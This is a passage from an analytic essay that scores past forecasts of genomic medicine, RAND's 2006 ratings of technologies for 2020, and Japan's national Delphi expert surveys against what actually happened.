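| NIH, 2004 | $1,000 by 2014 | Just over $4,000 in mid-2015, below $1,000 around 2019 |
| Applied Biosystems, a manufacturer, 2009 | $1,000 in one to three years | About $7,700 in early 2012 |

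The cost of sequencing a genome fell faster than OTA had assumed and faster than computing costs, but not faster than funders of new machines had hoped. NIH's target of $1,000 by 2014 was about five years too early according to its own institute's figures. It was close to right according to Illumina, the largest manufacturer, which said in January 2014 that its new machines had reached $1,000 per genome for customers who ran them on a very large scale. Applied Biosystems gave the most optimistic estimate, in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry.

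All these prices are for raw sequence. NHGRI leaves out the cost of identifying and interpreting a person's variants, which is the analysis a patient needs.

### One gene, one disease

Cystic fibrosis clogs the lungs with thick mucus. Children get it by inheriting a faulty copy of one gene from each parent. People with only one faulty copy are usually healthy, so they rarely know they are carriers. If both parents are carriers, each child has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. Scientists identified the most common mutation in 1989, and a test soon followed. The Office of Technology Assessment (1992) estimated that about 30,000 Americans had the disease and as many as 8 million were carriers.

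The Office of Technology Assessment expected carrier screening to become routine first in pregnancy care. It gave no date, but it was right about the setting. In 2001 the American professional bodies for obstetricians and medical geneticists told doctors to offer the test to couples who were planning or expecting a child, at first mainly to white couples and later to everyone. Respondents to the Office's survey who urged caution worried that insurers would misuse the results, that laboratories would make mistakes, and that there were too few genetics staff. Congress dealt with part of the insurance problem in 2008, when it barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds, but the shortage of staff remains.

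Prenatal testing then spread to many more women through a method that few people expected in the 1990s. Some of the DNA in a pregnant woman's blood comes from the placenta and usually matches the fetus. A fetus with Down's syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 where other fetuses have two. If a tenth of the DNA fragments come from the placenta, the blood contains 5% more of chromosome 21 than usual:

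(0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) / 2 = 1.05

To detect such a small excess of DNA from one chromosome, a laboratory must count millions of fragments, and the new machines made this affordable. American companies began selling the prenatal blood test in 2011. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has recommended since 2020 that doctors offer it in every pregnancy. England's National Health Service (NHS) has offered it since 2021 to women whose first screening shows a raised chance of a chromosomal condition. In 1999 the head of the US genome institute noted that sampling was becoming less invasive, but he came no closer to predicting the test.

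Sequencing has also become an ordinary way to investigate a child's unexplained illness. The UK government's *Genome UK* (2022) describes the NHS in England as the first health service to offer whole genome sequencing in routine care. In a pilot of the project that led to this service, doctors found a diagnosis for about a quarter of patients with a suspected rare disease. Most of these families had already seen several specialists without getting a diagnosis.

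### A genome for every newborn

The British government's 2003 white paper, *Our Inheritance, Our Future*, suggested that the NHS might one day screen babies at birth and produce "a comprehensive map of their key genetic markers" (quoted in BioNews' *Genetic profiling of babies is not coming soon*). Doctors would then use the map throughout the person's life to tailor prevention and treatment. The government asked its advisory body, the Human Genetics Commission, to study the idea with the National Screening Committee.

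According to BioNews, they concluded in their joint 2005 report that routine profiling was unlikely to be affordable for at least another 20 years, although companies would probably sell such tests sooner. The Register's *UK commission rejects infant DNA profiling* (2005) reported that Helena Kennedy, who chaired the commission, also cited ethical, legal and social barriers.

Both forecasts proved right. American companies were selling genome scans to adults within three years, and in 2025, 20 years later, no country routinely sequenced all its newborns. England was testing the idea on 100,000 babies in the Generation Study. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *The Generation Study exploring genome sequencing in newborns* (2025), the study covers more than 200 conditions, and the organisers expect about 99% of babies to have no relevant finding. It is more modest than the white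 paper's scheme because it looks for rare treatable diseases rather than a child's chances of heart disease at sixty. But it also explores whether a stored genome could be useful over a lifetime.

BioNews' *NHS ten year plan includes ambition to offer genome sequencing* reports that the government has since made universal sequencing at birth a long-term ambition in its ten-year health plan. In *Government’s plan to genome sequence every baby at birth from 2035* (2025), medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, says that by October 2025 the study had sequenced 20,000 to 25,000 babies, with 60 possible findings and one confirmed. The possible findings amount to about 0.3% of the babies, well under the 1% expected, though some results may still have been on their way, and confirming a rare disease takes time.

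In New York, a similar study called GUARDIAN reported on its first 4,000 babies in 2024. About 3.7% screened positive, most of them for a common enzyme deficiency that causes problems mainly when triggered by certain foods and drugs. The rate therefore depends heavily on which conditions the organisers chose to screen for.

Newborn screening has expanded steadily without whole genomes. *The UK National Screening Committee, the Newborn Genomes Programme* (2025) reports that countries in the Global North screen babies for at least 20 diseases with biochemical tests. These tests measure the harmful substance itself, so doctors don't have to guess whether an unfamiliar genetic variant matters. Any sequencing programme has to find enough extra sick children to justify its cost. England has about 570,000 births a year, so sequencing alone would cost about $285 million annually, even at $500 a genome.

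### John's risks in 2010

In the best-known official account of genomic medicine, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999), the head of the US genome institute, imagined a 23-year-old smoker named John who visits his doctor in 2010 about high cholesterol. John takes 15 genetic tests from a cheek swab and gets the results a week later. His risk is six times the average for lung cancer, four times for colon cancer, and two and a half times for coronary heart disease. His doctor prescribes a preventive drug chosen to suit his genes, schedules yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45, and sends him to a support group, where he gives up smoking.

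*Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins and McKusick, 2001) forecast that genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response "will reach the medical mainstream in the next decade or so". The forecast was wrong about disease risk, and in 2026 such prediction is still not mainstream except for people with strong inherited risks, such as faults in the BRCA breast cancer genes. In 2010 Collins acknowledged that the genome project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

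Genomics did not reach everyday medicine on schedule mainly because nearly all the variants found to affect common diseases have tiny effects. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reported in 2009 that fewer than 20 genes had been linked to complex diseases before 2005, and about 500 more in the four years after. Its example was a variant that raises risk by 20%, so that six people in a hundred get the disease instead of five. By contrast, Collins's invented patient had single genes, or pairs of genes, that multiplied his risk by up to six.

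Adding up many variants helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose that 100 variants affect a disease, that half of all copies in the population are the risky version, and that each risky copy multiplies a person's odds by 1.1. The logarithm of the odds then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (ln 1.1)²) ≈ 0.67

If a typical person has a 5% risk of a disease, someone two standard deviations above the average genetic risk score has 3.8 times the odds, or a risk of about 17%. Only one person in 44 scores higher than that. Most people at this level never get the disease, and about nine in ten cases occur among people with lower scores.

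Real polygenic scores perform no better. In 2023 Aroon Hingorani and colleagues examined 926 published scores and found that, when set to wrongly flag 5% of healthy people, a typical score identified only 11% of those who became ill. Supporters can cite a 2018 study by Amit Khera and colleagues, which found that 8% of people with European ancestry had at least three times the usual risk of coronary disease, twenty times as many as carry a single rare mutation with a comparable effect. But a doctor can already identify many of these high-risk people by measuring cholesterol and blood pressure, and would treat them with the same drugs.

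Collins also expected John's results to create a "teachable moment", but in 2016 Gareth Hollands and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found no evidence that telling people their genetic risk leads them to stop smoking, eat better or exercise more. As for John's colonoscopies, an expert panel that advises the US government has recommended since 2021 that all adults start bowel cancer screening at 45, whatever their genes.

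Risk scores did reach the public, through mail-order tests. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the White House, noted that companies were offering to check half a million points in a customer's genome for as little as $1,000. The price soon fell to about $100. The best-known company, 23andMe, eventually had around 15 million customers, though many bought its kit to learn about their ancestry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered it to stop selling health reports in 2013, then began allowing them again in 2015, a few at a time.

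23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, two years after hackers obtained data on 6.9 million people. A non-profit led by its co-founder bought it for $305 million. Customers had little reason to buy a second test because inherited DNA hardly changes, and the first test had seldom given them medical information they could act on.

### Drugs matched to genes

Forecasts about cancer drugs were more accurate. *Personalised medicines* (2005), a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, forecast that several gene-matched products would enter mainstream care over ten to twenty years, mostly for cancer. It also forecast that drugs would routinely be developed together with tests to identify the right patients. Both forecasts were correct. Cancer cells have altered genes, so a drug that blocks the altered protein can work in patients who have the change and fail in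 the rest. Doctors now routinely test lung, breast and bowel tumours before choosing treatment.

Collins gave three examples of how genes would guide the use of existing drugs, and none became routine. He expected a variant of the APOE gene to show which Alzheimer's patients would benefit from the drug tacrine, but tacrine damaged the liver and doctors stopped using it. He thought a variant that affects cholesterol might show which heart patients would benefit from the drug pravastatin, but pooled data on more than 13,000 people later did not confirm this. He also suggested testing women for a blood-clotting variant before they took the contraceptive pill, but medical guidelines advise against testing everyone because clots are rare even among carriers.

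Matching drugs to patients' genes has worked best in cystic fibrosis. When the health secretary John Reid presented the 2003 white paper to the House of Commons, he promised £2.5 million towards a gene therapy cure and said that patients rarely lived beyond their twenties (Hansard, 2003). A large British trial of gene therapy in 2015 brought only a modest benefit. Pills that help the faulty protein work changed patients' lives instead. The first reached American patients in 2012 and suited about 4% of them, and a combination approved in 2019 suits around 90%. Collins had described this general approach in 1999, with a different drug.

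Outside cancer and a few rare diseases, doctors still rarely choose drugs based on a patient's genes. A specialist quoted by the Genomics Education Programme, which trains NHS staff, says the NHS does this for a small number of genes. Since 2020, English hospitals have checked patients for a dangerous sensitivity to one common type of chemotherapy. In 2024 NICE, which decides what the NHS should pay for, recommended a genetic test before stroke patients take the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel.

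### Proof, payment and time

Two drugs that the Lords named as examples in 2009 show why some tests spread and others stalled. The HIV drug abacavir causes a severe allergic reaction in a few per cent of patients, nearly all of whom carry one genetic variant. In a trial of almost 2,000 people published in 2008, testing for the variant and withholding the drug from carriers eliminated the confirmed reactions, and clinics adopted the test quickly. The right dose of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is harder to predict because it depends on several genes, diet and other medicines. In one of two large trials in 2013, gene-guided dosing improved control of clotting, but in the other it made no difference. Drug companies also brought out replacements whose dose hardly depends on the patient's genes. The Royal Society's group had expected firms to prefer such drugs.

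Testing many genes in advance could let one swab guide prescriptions for life. In 2023 Jesse Swen and colleagues published a trial of a 12-gene panel in nearly 7,000 European patients. Among those with a variant that called for a change of treatment, 21% had a significant adverse reaction when doctors used the results, against 28% when they didn't. But the gap was just as large among all patients, most of whom had no such variant. Gene-guided dosing can't have helped patients whose dose didn't change, so part of the improvement probably came from patients and doctors knowing who had been tested.

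Hereditary haemochromatosis, which makes the body store too much iron, looked ideal for mass testing in 1999. About one person in 300 of northern European descent has it, most cases involve a single mutation, and regular blood removal prevents the damage. But Collins himself warned that nobody could yet say which people with two faulty copies of the gene would fall ill. A 2002 study of 41,000 Californians put the share who did at under 1%, while in British data published in 2019, about a fifth of men with two faulty copies received a diagnosis. The twenty-year argument over one well-understood gene suggests that a full set of risk tests would take a long time to validate.

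The shortage of such studies was predictable. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US government's public health agency, called the scenario in Collins's lecture optimistic and pointed out how little anyone was investing in the research it required. One cause, according to the Royal Society's group, is that most medicines the NHS uses are cheap and off-patent, so no company gains by proving that a test would improve their use. The white paper set aside £4 million for this work. Insurers and health services wait for such proof before paying for tests. From 2009 Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, covered warfarin gene tests only for patients in trials.

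Doctors' time is also scarce. Collins expected family doctors to practise most genetic medicine, but noted that most of them had never had an hour of formal teaching in genetics. A full-time family doctor in England has roughly 2,200 patients. Spending half an hour with each to discuss a set of risk scores would take 1,100 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Computer systems can shorten the work only if they show the result when the doctor writes a prescription, and NHS record systems mostly can't do this yet.

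### Was the revolution a myth?

In 2004 the innovation researchers Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin argued in *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* that biotechnology was following the slow, incremental path of earlier technologies, and that policymakers who expected a sudden transformation of medicine had misread the evidence. In *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true*, Joyner and Paneth (2019) revisited Collins's lecture after twenty years and concluded that his predictions had failed.

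Prenatal tests, rare-disease diagnosis and tumour testing are now ordinary medicine, as defenders of the reports point out, but the benefits reach fewer people than that suggests. John Marquart and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 8.3% of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug aimed at a genetic change in their tumour, and that 4.9% would benefit. Allison Kurian and colleagues found that only 6.8% of patients diagnosed with cancer in California and Georgia between 2013 and 2019 had a test for inherited risk within two years. The figure was 39% among women with ovarian cancer, although American guidelines recommend offering the test to all of them.

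The critics therefore have the better case on common disease, the main promise to the public. Their case is weaker on rare disease and pregnancy, where test results can give families clear answers they can act on. Nightingale and Martin's claim about pace fits the evidence better than their word "myth".

The verdicts below are judgements. This section omits price forecasts because they do not predict any use of genomics, and the 2003 white paper because it said only that benefits would come "in time".

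| Forecast | Use | Extent | Timing | Route | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, cystic fibrosis carrier tests (1992) | Right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Right | Partly right |
| Collins, disease risk (1999 and 2001) | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Cannot be scored |
| Collins, drug response (1999 and 2001) | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Cannot be scored |
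| Royal Society, gene-matched drugs (2005) | Right | Right | Right | Right | Cannot be scored |
| Human Genetics Commission, newborn profiling (2005) | Right | Cannot be scored | Right | Right | Cannot be scored |
| House of Lords, genomic tests across the NHS (2009) | Right | Cannot be scored | Wrong | Partly right | Cannot be scored |

The House of Lords report on genomic medicine was too optimistic about timing, and the government's forecast was closer. The health minister Dawn Primarolo told the Lords' inquiry that patients would not see most of the benefits for at least a decade. The committee rejected this, and its chairman, Lord Patel, expected a huge impact "over the next few years", according to BioNews' *House of Lords genomic medicine report calls for NHS overhaul* (2009). England's national genomic service started only in 2018, and most patients have still had no contact with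 it. Specialists who discussed the report at workshops the winter after it was published also found it "lacking in evidence", according to the PHG Foundation (2010), a British health policy group.

A forecaster who simply assumed in 1999 that family doctors would not be using genetic risk tests in 2010 would have been more accurate than Collins. The Royal Society's group made a harder forecast, predicting which field would change first and roughly when. It expected the speed of change to depend more on clinical usefulness and cost-effectiveness than on the technology.

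## How well did one report covering all four technologies do?

RAND's 2006 study for the National Intelligence Council lets us test whether forecasters could tell which technologies would spread. Its researchers rated mobile information access, biometrics, civilian drones and genetic tests for 2020 on the same scales as hydrogen cars, electronic cash and dozens of other applications. The reports compared so far each covered only one field, so they don't allow this test.

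### How the researchers made the ratings

Silberglitt, Anton and colleagues (2006) worked on *The Global Technology Revolution 2020, In-Depth Analyses* from June 2004 to August 2005. RAND's technical specialists read scientific journals and magazines, judged how far laboratory work had progressed and how much investment it was attracting, and wrote background papers on biotechnology, nanotechnology, materials, information technology, drug delivery and terrorism. The team drew 56 applications from these papers. Nine regional specialists at RAND then advised on which applications suited the needs of each part of the world.

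RAND's press release for the study, *Advanced Countries Will Benefit Most from Progress in Technology* (2006), mentions discussions with experts in the United States and abroad, but the researchers thank only two specialists outside RAND by name for advice on the subject matter. Unlike the organisers of a Delphi survey, they didn't publish how much the experts' opinions varied. They also attached no percentages to their ratings, so a reader can't tell what probability they meant by "feasible".

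The technical scale has five steps and rates whether an application would be commercially possible by 2020. A second scale, implementation feasibility, was supposed to cover everything else, including cost, infrastructure and regulation. In practice, RAND's researchers roughly estimated the market and asked whether the application raised serious policy issues, so the scale mainly measures demand. Its four steps are a large market, a medium market, a medium or large market with serious policy disputes ("contested" below), and a niche market. The researchers also labelled each application's spread as either global or "moderated", meaning restricted by market, business sector, country or region.

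They combined these ratings into an index to choose the 16 leading applications:

index = number of sectors affected + technical rating (−2 to +2) + demand rating (−2 to +2) + 1 if global

The sectors are 12 areas of society, such as water, health and education. Cheap solar energy affects ten of them and scores 10 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 12. Cheap self-sufficient housing affects six, was rated technically unlikely, and scores 6 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 8. The cut-off was 6, so housing would have stayed on the list with a score of 7 even if it had received the worst technical rating.

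The researchers called the index very rough, but its oddities carried over into their analysis of 29 countries. They concluded that all 29, including Chad and Nepal, would have the scientific capacity to acquire self-sufficient housing by 2020, although their table listed such housing as unlikely to be commercially available anywhere.

### Fourteen everyday applications

The table gives the ratings for the applications closest to daily life. The last column is a judgement. "Common" means the application is an ordinary purchase or service for a large share of its intended users in several countries, and "some" means it has real customers, but they are a minority or mainly specialists.

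| Application | Technical rating | Demand rating | Spread | Use in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous information access | Highly feasible | Medium market | Restricted | Common |
| Rural wireless | Highly feasible | Large market | Global | Common |
| Radio tags on products and people | Highly feasible | Medium market | Global | Some |
| Hybrid vehicles | Highly feasible | Large market | Global | Some |
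| Genetic screening | Highly feasible | Contested | Global | Some |
| Cheap solar energy | Feasible | Medium market | Restricted | Some |
| Wearable computers | Uncertain | Medium market | Restricted | Some |
| Commercial drones | Uncertain | Niche | Restricted | Some |
| Electronic transactions | Uncertain | Large market | Global | Hardly any |
| Biometrics as sole identification | Uncertain | Contested | Restricted | Hardly any |
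| Print-to-order books | Unlikely | Large market | Global | Some |
| Drugs tailored to genetics | Unlikely | Medium market | Restricted | Some |
| Cheap self-sufficient housing | Unlikely | Large market | Global | Hardly any |
| Hydrogen vehicles | Highly unlikely | Large market | Global | Hardly any |

The researchers also included the internet in their table, with the highest rating on every scale, but only for comparison. It already existed, so there is no forecast to score.

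### The four technologies

Ubiquitous information access meant portable devices that could find and store text, music and video anywhere, which describes the smartphone well. The researchers expected a large market concentrated in rich countries, because devices and services would cost too much elsewhere. By the end of 2020, about four billion people used the internet on a mobile phone, most of them in poorer countries, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

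The biometrics entry concerned an extreme case, in which a fingerprint or face would be the only thing a person needed on any identity document. That didn't happen, but "uncertain" would have fitted either outcome. The background paper on information technology was more useful. It predicted that most systems would use biometrics as a second password, to confirm a claimed identity rather than pick a stranger out of a crowd. Phones came close to this, although they mostly use biometrics in place of typing the first password.

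The researchers listed forests, farmland, dams, wildlife reserves and firefighting as likely uses for commercial drones, but left out photography, which became the main use. Their description of drones as "niche" was still fair, since most buyers are specialists. They were too cautious in doubting whether drones would be commercially possible at all.

The researchers were right that genetic screening would be possible and contested. They expected objections from governments and the public to hold it back, but the weak predictive power of most common genetic variants was a bigger obstacle.

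Their rating of drugs tailored to genetics was wrong when they published it, because doctors were already prescribing trastuzumab for breast tumours with extra copies of one gene. The researchers may have meant only inherited genes, since they wrote of drugs for specific populations, but the first cystic fibrosis pill met that narrower definition in 2012. Their chapter on biotechnology trends also contradicts the rating, because it lists personalised medicine among the applications that *will* be technically feasible by 2020. The same list includes designing drugs by computer and genetically modified insects, which the table marks as uncertain.

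### From village phones to self-sufficient houses

Rural wireless was the researchers' best forecast, though they underestimated how far it would spread. They expected middle- and upper-class people everywhere to have wireless access by 2020. That year, mobile networks able to carry internet data reached about 93% of the world's population, according to the UN's International Telecommunication Union. Use lagged behind coverage, with 37% of rural households having internet access at home in 2019, compared with 72% of urban ones.

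The forecast for "electronic transactions" failed by the researchers' own definition, which was the widespread use of *anonymous* digital credentials and electronic cash. Readers could easily count it as a success because about 850 million people in China were paying online by the end of 2020, but payments by card and phone leave a record tied to a named account. Bitcoin hides names but publishes every transaction, and it remained mostly an investment.

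The researchers had imagined wearable computers in clothing, handbags and jewellery, but the devices arrived on the wrist. The researchers did correctly name health monitoring as a use. Pew Research Center found that 21% of American adults regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker in 2019. A federal health survey with a broader question put the figure at more than a third in 2022.

As evidence for radio tags, RAND's researchers cited grocery stores and large retailers that used them to track pallets, and companies that put them in staff ID cards. They took Walmart's use as a sign of momentum because it had told its largest suppliers to tag pallets and cases. Walmart gave up most of that programme within a few years. Clothing chains such as Zara later tagged individual garments so that staff could count a rack of shirts in seconds, while food shops kept the printed barcode. People did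 become traceable, but more through their phones than through tags.

Hybrid cars were already on sale in 2006, so the open question was how many people would buy them. In 2020 they made up about 3% of new cars in the United States and 12% in the European Union. By 2025 the EU share was about a third, counting cars whose electric motor only assists the engine. The researchers did not include ordinary battery cars among their 56 applications. They suggested that plug-in hybrids might serve until hydrogen cars were ready, but in 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide could be plugged in, and most of those ran on batteries alone.

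Toyota began selling a hydrogen car in December 2014, so "highly unlikely" was too strong for a scale about commercial availability. But the rating was a good guide to daily life. The International Energy Agency counted about 35,000 fuel-cell vehicles in the world at the end of 2020, and drivers outside a few regions still have nowhere to refuel one.

The researchers hoped that new materials made from plastics and nanoparticles would make solar energy cheap. Instead, it became cheap because manufacturers, mainly in China, made conventional silicon panels in enormous quantities. The cost of power from new large solar plants fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020. The researchers also expected solar to struggle wherever a working grid and ordinary fuels were available, yet most panels now feed a grid. Solar supplied about 3% of the world's electricity in 2020 and 7% in 2024. It has also spread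 to poorer countries. Pakistan, which the researchers classed as scientifically lagging, imported 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024.

The researchers thought print-to-order books, which they defined as single copies that a publisher prints only after receiving an order, were unlikely by 2020. This is puzzling, because in 2005 Amazon had bought a company that printed books this way, and the background paper on information technology predicted that printing on demand would become normal practice in the industry. Self-publishing authors now rely on it, while large publishers still print most of their books in advance. The rating was a reasonable guess about publishers' habits, but it underestimated the technology.

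Cheap houses that supply their own energy for heating, cooling and cooking are still rare. About 2.4 billion people were cooking with wood, charcoal, kerosene or similar fuels in 2020. The researchers correctly identified cost as the probable obstacle.

### Did higher ratings go with wider use?

The counts below group the 14 applications by rating.

| Rating | Applications | Common in 2020 | Some use | Hardly any |
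|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: feasible or highly feasible | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Technical: uncertain | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical: unlikely or highly unlikely | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Demand: large market | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Demand: medium market | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Demand: contested or niche | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Spread: global | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Spread: restricted | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Higher technical ratings were associated with wider use, but higher ratings on the other two scales were not. There are 56 pairs of applications in which one was more widely used in 2020 than the other. The more widely used application had the higher technical rating in 40 pairs, the lower in four, and the same rating in 12. On the demand scale, it had the higher rating in 16 pairs and the lower in 24. That poor result is partly due to self-sufficient housing, which hardly anybody could buy, so demand for it went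 untested. Without the pairs that include it, the figures are 16 and 17, about what guessing would produce.

Since 2020, hybrids, solar panels and wearables have become common by the same definition, which has widened the gap between the technical groups. The common applications now include four of the six rated feasible or better, one of the four rated uncertain, and none of the four rated unlikely or worse.

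The researchers also described everything in the best corner of their table as likely to be implemented widely in 2020. That covers five of these 14 applications: information access, rural wireless, radio tags, hybrids and solar. Two of the five were common by then. If leaving an application out of that corner counts as a forecast that it would not be common, the researchers were right about 11 of the 14, while a forecaster who expected none to become common would have been right about 12. Judged by use today, the researchers are right about 12 and that forecaster about nine. The researchers' choice of applications was sound, but 2020 was too early for some of them.

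Fourteen applications chosen for their closeness to daily life could make the report look more accurate than it was, so it helps to look at whole rows of the table. The two lowest technical rows contain 12 applications, including brain implants, memory-enhancing drugs, quantum computers and humanoid robots that stand in for their owners. None of the 12 was in common use in 2020. The top row contains ten, including phones, rural wireless and genetically modified crops, which farmers planted on about 190 million hectares in 2019.

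The technical scale is weakest in the middle, because the researchers marked 21 of the 56 applications "uncertain", a rating that no outcome could have proved wrong. Those 21 included some large changes, such as cancer treatments that use the patient's own immune system, which became standard for several cancers during the 2010s.

### Where the errors lay

The technical scale had the fewest errors, and those for everyday applications were all underestimates. The researchers underrated print-to-order books and gene-matched drugs, which were already on sale, and hydrogen cars, which were on sale within nine years. They overrated animal organs for human patients, which they rated feasible by 2020, but surgeons first put a pig's heart into a living person in January 2022.

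The demand scale was much less reliable. Hydrogen cars and anonymous electronic cash both received the top rating, which meant a strong need in a large market and no serious policy issues. But David Chaum's company DigiCash had sold anonymous electronic cash in the 1990s and gone bankrupt in 1998. Governments also restrict anonymous payments because criminals use them to launder money. Hydrogen cars need a new network of filling stations, which the researchers treated as a technical obstacle even though they had defined the demand scale to include infrastructure.

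The scale also didn't measure whether people had a good enough alternative. Card payments were convenient for shoppers who didn't care about anonymity, and battery cars could charge from the existing electricity grid.

Another flaw is that the scale mixes market size with controversy. An application that raised serious policy issues could not score above "contested", however many people wanted it. Genetically modified crops fell into this category and spread anyway. The researchers made an exception for radio tags, which they admitted raised privacy concerns, because Walmart was already using them.

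The worst errors were about where applications would spread. The researchers thought China, India, Russia and Poland would have the scientific capacity to acquire 12 of the 16 leading applications by 2020. RAND described the other four (information access, networks of sensors in public places, wearable computers and engineered tissue) as "unlikely to be widely adopted outside the most scientifically advanced countries". By the end of 2020 China had almost a billion mobile internet users. Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Huawei, were among the five largest makers of wearables, and by industry estimates China was on course to have more than half of the world's surveillance cameras.

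The researchers made this mistake because they judged each country's future capacity mostly from current statistics on science, education and infrastructure, and assumed that a sophisticated product needs a sophisticated buyer. A smartphone is hard to design and make, but once factories were producing phones in huge numbers, a farmer in Kenya needed only a little money and a signal to use one. Kenya was in the lagging group, yet about seven in ten Kenyan adults had a mobile money account by 2021. The assumption works better for hospital technology, where a country needs trained staff for every treatment.

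The researchers also labelled the spread of sensor networks as global, although in their country analysis they expected only seven of the 29 countries to be able to acquire them. They explained that global did not mean universal, but a label that can cover anything from a quarter of the countries to all of them is not very informative.

### The earlier report for 2015

RAND had done a similar study for the same client five years earlier. Anton, Silberglitt and Schneider (2001) called that study, *The Global Technology Revolution*, a "quick foresight". It covered biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology, while other RAND teams handled information technology. It gave no ratings, and the high-growth and low-growth futures it described for each field together cover almost any outcome, so only the claims in its text can be scored.

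Several of those claims were too optimistic. The report said that human lifespans would probably be growing markedly faster by 2015. American life expectancy rose by about two years between 2000 and 2015, about as much as in the previous fifteen years, and hardly changed after 2010. The report also predicted clothes that would adjust to the weather, monitor the wearer's vital signs and deliver medicine. Such clothes were still rare novelties in 2015, although fitness wristbands were already selling in the millions.

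Anton and colleagues did better on genetic engineering. They doubted that cloning a human would be technically possible by 2015, but expected gene therapy, some rogue experiments and a controversy "in full swing" by then. European regulators approved a gene therapy in 2012. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first editing of genes in human embryos, and in December researchers from many countries met in Washington to debate what limits to set. Anton and colleagues were also right not to expect large effects by 2015 from quantum computers or from building objects atom by atom, which they called "wild cards".

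The 2006 study was more cautious about some of the same ideas. Its researchers rated memory drugs unlikely, although the 2001 study had listed them among the advances that might lengthen and improve life. They also downgraded smart clothing to "uncertain". These changes were improvements, and the ratings made the 2006 study far easier to check.

The verdicts below are judgements on each study as a whole.

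| Forecast | Use | Extent | Timing | Route | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2001, for 2015 | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Partly right |
| RAND, 2006, for 2020 | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |

Both teams correctly expected less privacy, but the first was wrong about lifespans. The 2006 team also correctly predicted disputes over surveillance and modified crops, but it expected the economic benefits of the most advanced applications to go mainly to countries that were already ahead. Its forecast is rated "wrong" on route because phones, wearables and solar panels reached poorer countries much sooner than the team thought possible.

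## What happened to the predictions in Japan's and Britain's national expert surveys?

RAND's 2006 ratings came from one team and all referred to a single year, whereas a national Delphi survey asks thousands of experts similar questions and has each of them give a date. Japan has run twelve since 1971 and has checked the older ones. Britain ran one, in 1994, and one researcher later checked part of it. The results seem to conflict. Japanese evaluators judged about 70% of their old topics at least partly realised. Most of the British statements checked were due by 2004, but only a fraction had happened by 2006.

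### From a topic to a date

Panels of specialists write the topics. For the 2019 survey, NISTEP set up seven panels with 74 members, who wrote 702 topics. For the latest one, eight panels wrote roughly 836 topics looking ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). In the older surveys, each topic specified whether scientists would explain something, engineers would develop it, firms would put it to practical use, or the public would use it widely.

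*The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) describes a survey of 932 topics carried out in autumn 2014. NISTEP recruited respondents through more than 100 learned societies. Respondents chose the sub-fields they knew and rated their own expertise on each topic. Those who said they had no expertise in a topic skipped it, but about six in ten of those who answered rated their expertise as low. They said whether the development had already happened, would happen or would not happen, or that they didn't know. Those who expected it to happen gave a year up to 2050, and the median of these years became the forecast.

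The forecast date therefore leaves out everyone who doubts the development will happen. If 60 of 100 experts expect it and give years with a median of 2030, and the other 40 answer "no" or "don't know", the forecast is 2030. Yet only about 30 of the 100 expect the development by that year. NISTEP counts the doubters separately, so readers can allow for them.

In the second round, the same people see a summary of everybody's answers and can change their own.

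### What the second round changes

Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds, ignoring any shift of a year or less. The table gives the share of topics affected.

| Change between rounds | Date of technical realisation | Date of use in society |
|---|---|---|
| Median moved later | 22% | 25% |
| Median moved earlier | 6% | 6% |
| Middle half of the answers became narrower | 41% | 57% |
| Middle half of the answers became wider | 9% | 9% |

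The typical delay was two or three years, which is small given how imprecise the answers were. Experts mostly think in round numbers, and in the first round 65% of the topics had a technical date of exactly 2020 or 2025. Answers on importance, ethics and policy hardly changed.

About 15% of the answers on technical dates and 18% of those on use in society changed. The changes went towards the most common answer more than twice as often as away from it. Experts who had named an early year chose a later one, and those who had named a year after 2030 often chose one five or ten years earlier.

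The second round mainly produces agreement. Between rounds, the experts learn what their colleagues think but nothing new about the technology, so a narrower range of answers isn't evidence of a better forecast. The slight shift to later dates probably improves accuracy if experts tend to be too optimistic.

Differences between the survey's two rounds may be due more to people dropping out than to people changing their minds. In 2014, only 45% of respondents returned for the second round, compared with more than 80% in earlier surveys, and the average number of answers per topic fell from 64 to 29. In the first round, the answers of those who later dropped out differed from the answers of those who stayed by more than the results of the two rounds differed from each other.

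A consensus forecast also hides the views of the few experts who expect a breakthrough early. A few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents to a Japanese survey suggested that an early breakthrough was possible, but the median did not reflect their view. Cloning is a similar case. In 1971, experts expected scientists to reproduce laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. Experts in the 1997 survey, who answered just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep, expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo, who ran several of these evaluations, thinks the 1971 date should be read loosely, as a sign that about half the experts thought cloning was possible in the long run.

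For these reasons, NISTEP based its main analysis of the 2014 survey on the first round, but it still asked respondents to answer twice in the 2019 and 2024 surveys.

### How Japan marks its old topics

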